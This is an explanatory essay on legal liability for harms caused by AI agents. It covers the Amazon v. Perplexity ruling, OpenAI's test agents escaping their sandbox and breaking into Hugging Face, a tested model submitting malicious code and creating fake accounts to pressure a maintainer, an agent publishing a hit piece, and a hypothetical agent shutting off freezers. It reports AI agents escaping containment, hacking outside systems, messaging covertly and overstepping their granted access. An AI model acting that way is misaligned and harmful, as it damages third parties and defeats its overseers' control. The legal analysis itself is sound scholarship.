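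California's AB 316 stops defendants in civil suits from blaming an AI's autonomy. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the "comparative fault of any other person or entity", according to the law's full text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. A deployer and the framework's author can therefore blame each other, but not the agent. The author might also argue that a framework without a model isn't AI under this law, because the law's definition requires a system that infers how to produce its outputs.

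### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to whoever "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit had to decide who accesses a website when an AI agent visits it.

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out, but Perplexity kept letting customers use it there and got around Amazon's block by not identifying the assistant as an agent. Amazon sued under the federal law and its California counterpart, and in March won an order blocking the assistant.

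The Ninth Circuit threw out that order on 4 August. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the page (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Only the user's computer contacts Amazon. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On that reasoning, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. At oral argument, Judge Eric Tung had suggested a different analogy, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in, according to Stockopedia.

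Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The decision is narrow and concerns a preliminary order. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and they said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might differ if the company providing the agent had more control over it, or if that company's servers contacted the website directly.

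An open framework running on the user's own computer is an easier case than Comet because the framework's author usually has no part in what happens after installation, whereas Perplexity's servers choose each click. A company that supplies a hosted model to the framework is roughly in Perplexity's position. A company that runs the whole agent on its own servers is at greater risk than either.

The ruling is less favorable to users, because it treats them as the ones who access the website. The judges worried that ordinary people could face criminal charges for using an agent, and gave this as a further reason to read the law narrowly. The law's intent requirement gives users some protection. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes a general consensus that the companies whose agents broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 probably did not violate the federal law, partly because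 no human decided to break in.

Robert Morris, the usual counterexample, wrote a self-copying program to enter other people's computers, and it disabled thousands of them after he released it in 1988. A jury convicted him although he had not meant to do damage, and an appeals court held that he only had to intend the unauthorized access. Someone who tells an agent to find a cheap flight does not intend unauthorized access, even if the agent breaks into an airline's system to find one. British law has a similar gap, because its basic hacking offence requires the defendant to know that the access is unauthorized.

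### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its released and unreleased models could hack. The models ran as agents with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and they were not supposed to have internet access. They used flaws in an internal software server to get online and leave one another messages. They also broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, using leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws, and gained wide access to its servers and took some private data.

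OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these actions as ones "that no human directed", but it also contains facts that would help a plaintiff prove carelessness. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. Many agents were also working on tasks that may have had no solution. During the incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed in their messages came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

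Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September. It alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking law. It is seeking an order against further unauthorized access but not damages, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

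OpenAI can't plausibly claim that it only supplied a tool, because it trained the models, built the test environment and ran the agents. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST calling it "both the developer and deployer". Even the Perplexity ruling is awkward for OpenAI, because if an agent is a tool and its user does the accessing, OpenAI was the user here.

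The anti-hacking provision LASST relies on still requires the defendant to act "knowingly", and AB 316 doesn't remove that requirement. It only stops OpenAI from blaming the AI. LASST alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew about the access or were willfully blind to it (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The warning signs from May partly support this, but staff could have known that agents had reached the internet without knowing they would break into Hugging Face.

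The other difficulty is that the agents hacked Hugging Face, which has not joined the suit. LASST says it suffered its own injury because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others about the incident. A judge could decide that this was just the nonprofit's normal work.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue OpenAI without showing that its agents injured his office. He sued on 16 November under the state's unfair competition law and accused the company of creating a public nuisance, roughly a condition that endangers the community. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and repayment of money that people lost. He also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices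 and give up the profits it made from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

Bonta's case seems stronger because it concerns OpenAI's own decisions and its public promises about safety, so he may not have to prove that anyone there knowingly hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says he has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. That argument might persuade a legislature to regulate the whole industry, but it is a poor defense against a charge of carelessness. Tugboat owners without radios lost with a similar defense in 1932.

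### A tester running another company's model

In another July 2026 incident, the developer and the deployer were different organizations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

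If the code had damaged someone's computer, the institute would have been the obvious first defendant, because it ran the test and the model could not have reached the real project without an internet connection. But the institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), also gives a victim an argument against Anthropic. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. A clearer warning from the tester would therefore probably not have prevented the attack, which suggests that the model's training was part of the cause.

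Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment that month. The company could reply that an expert tester should expect dangerous behavior when the safeguards are off. That is a good argument for putting most of the blame on the institute. An American victim might still prefer to sue Anthropic, because the institute belongs to a foreign government and could claim immunity in an American court.

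### An individual's OpenClaw agent

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent because the project wanted human contributors for that kind of task. The agent researched him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh describes this in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

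The person running the agent later contacted him anonymously. They said they had not told it to attack him and had not read the post before it appeared. But they had written instructions telling the agent to hold strong opinions and not to back down, and when it reported comments on its work, they usually told it to respond without checking with them first.

No lawsuit seems to have followed. A defamation claim would have to identify a false statement of fact, and much of the post was opinion. If the post did contain a false statement of fact, the operator would be the natural defendant, since it looks careless to let an agent with those instructions publish posts about real people without reading them first. Steinberger would have a much better defense, because he supplied a general tool, while the operator chose the personality, connected the accounts and declined to review the posts. The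 site that hosted the blog could rely on Section 230.

The harm to Shambaugh's reputation was fairly small, but the case shows a practical problem with making the deployer responsible. Shambaugh learned the operator's side only because the operator chose to write to him. A victim who can't find the deployer has to turn to the software's suppliers, against whom the legal claims are weaker.

### Rules for downstream developers

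Legislators could also try to prevent such harm with rules for the people who adapt models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers developers who fine-tune or otherwise modify someone else's model. They can make it more capable or weaken its safety features, so rules that cover only the original developer may not work. The paper discusses three approaches:

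- Impose duties directly on downstream developers. This puts the duty on the person who adds the risk, but there are a great many such developers, and the rules could be hard to enforce and discourage useful work.
- Make the original developer reduce the risks of later changes, for example by restricting which modifications people can make.
- Use milder measures, such as voluntary guidance or clarifying how tort law applies to downstream developers.

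Williams and colleagues expect the second approach to be necessary. They think direct rules may also be justified where downstream developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Downstream developers can often do this with open weights, because the original developer can't enforce restrictions on a downloaded copy.

The EU's test counts the computing power someone spends on retraining a model, so it would not cover a framework whose author never changes the model's weights. But a framework can turn a model that describes an attack into a system that carries it out. If legislators want direct rules, the few most popular frameworks and registries are probably a better place to start than thousands of small developers. The rules could require approval before irreversible actions and basic checks on add-ons. Users could remove these protections from an open framework, but most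 would probably keep the defaults.

### The fishmonger's freezers

Suppose Omar manages a market building in California. He installs Tiller, an imaginary open agent framework, and connects it to a company's hosted model. He also installs an add-on for reading electricity meters. He tells the agent to cut the building's electricity bill by a fifth. Tiller asks for approval before contacting each new device. After a day of approving requests, Omar ignores a warning and turns the approvals off. The agent finds a tenant's freezer controller on the shared network, logs in with the factory password, and switches the freezers off overnight. The tenant, a fishmonger, loses $60,000 of stock.

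Omar is probably liable for negligence. He gave the agent a broad goal and access to his tenants' equipment, then removed the check that would have stopped it. The spoiled fish counts as physical damage, so the fishmonger avoids the limits on claims for purely financial loss. Omar probably hasn't committed a hacking offence, because he never decided to enter the controller.

Tiller's author has a good defense on these facts, since the default was safe and Omar ignored a warning. Suppose instead that Omar never touched the setting, and a faulty update turned approvals off for everyone. If the author learned of the fault and waited two weeks to fix it, the fishmonger would have a strong negligence claim against the author.

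The add-on's publisher is not liable if the add-on only reads meters. If the add-on contained hidden code that tried factory passwords on every device it found, a human would have decided on the break-ins, and the publisher could face hacking charges as well as a civil suit. The registry could probably use Section 230 as a defense against a claim over listing the add-on, but probably not against a claim over its own false safety label.

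The model's developer is a possible defendant if its tests had shown that the model often guessed passwords and the developer still sold it for use in agents without fixing this or warning customers. Because Omar used the hosted version, the developer may have logs of exactly what the model proposed. If he had downloaded the weights, the developer would have had no chance to block the request, and the fishmonger would have to argue that the developer should not have released the model in that condition.

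The fishmonger was also careless to leave the factory password unchanged. Suppose that, in the version with the faulty update, a jury assigns 60% of the fault to Omar for giving the agent such wide access, 25% to Tiller's author and 15% to the fishmonger. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, Omar owes $36,000 and the author owes $15,000. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses like this one, so the fishmonger could collect the full $51,000 from either of them. If Omar has no money or insurance, Tiller's author may have to pay the full amount.
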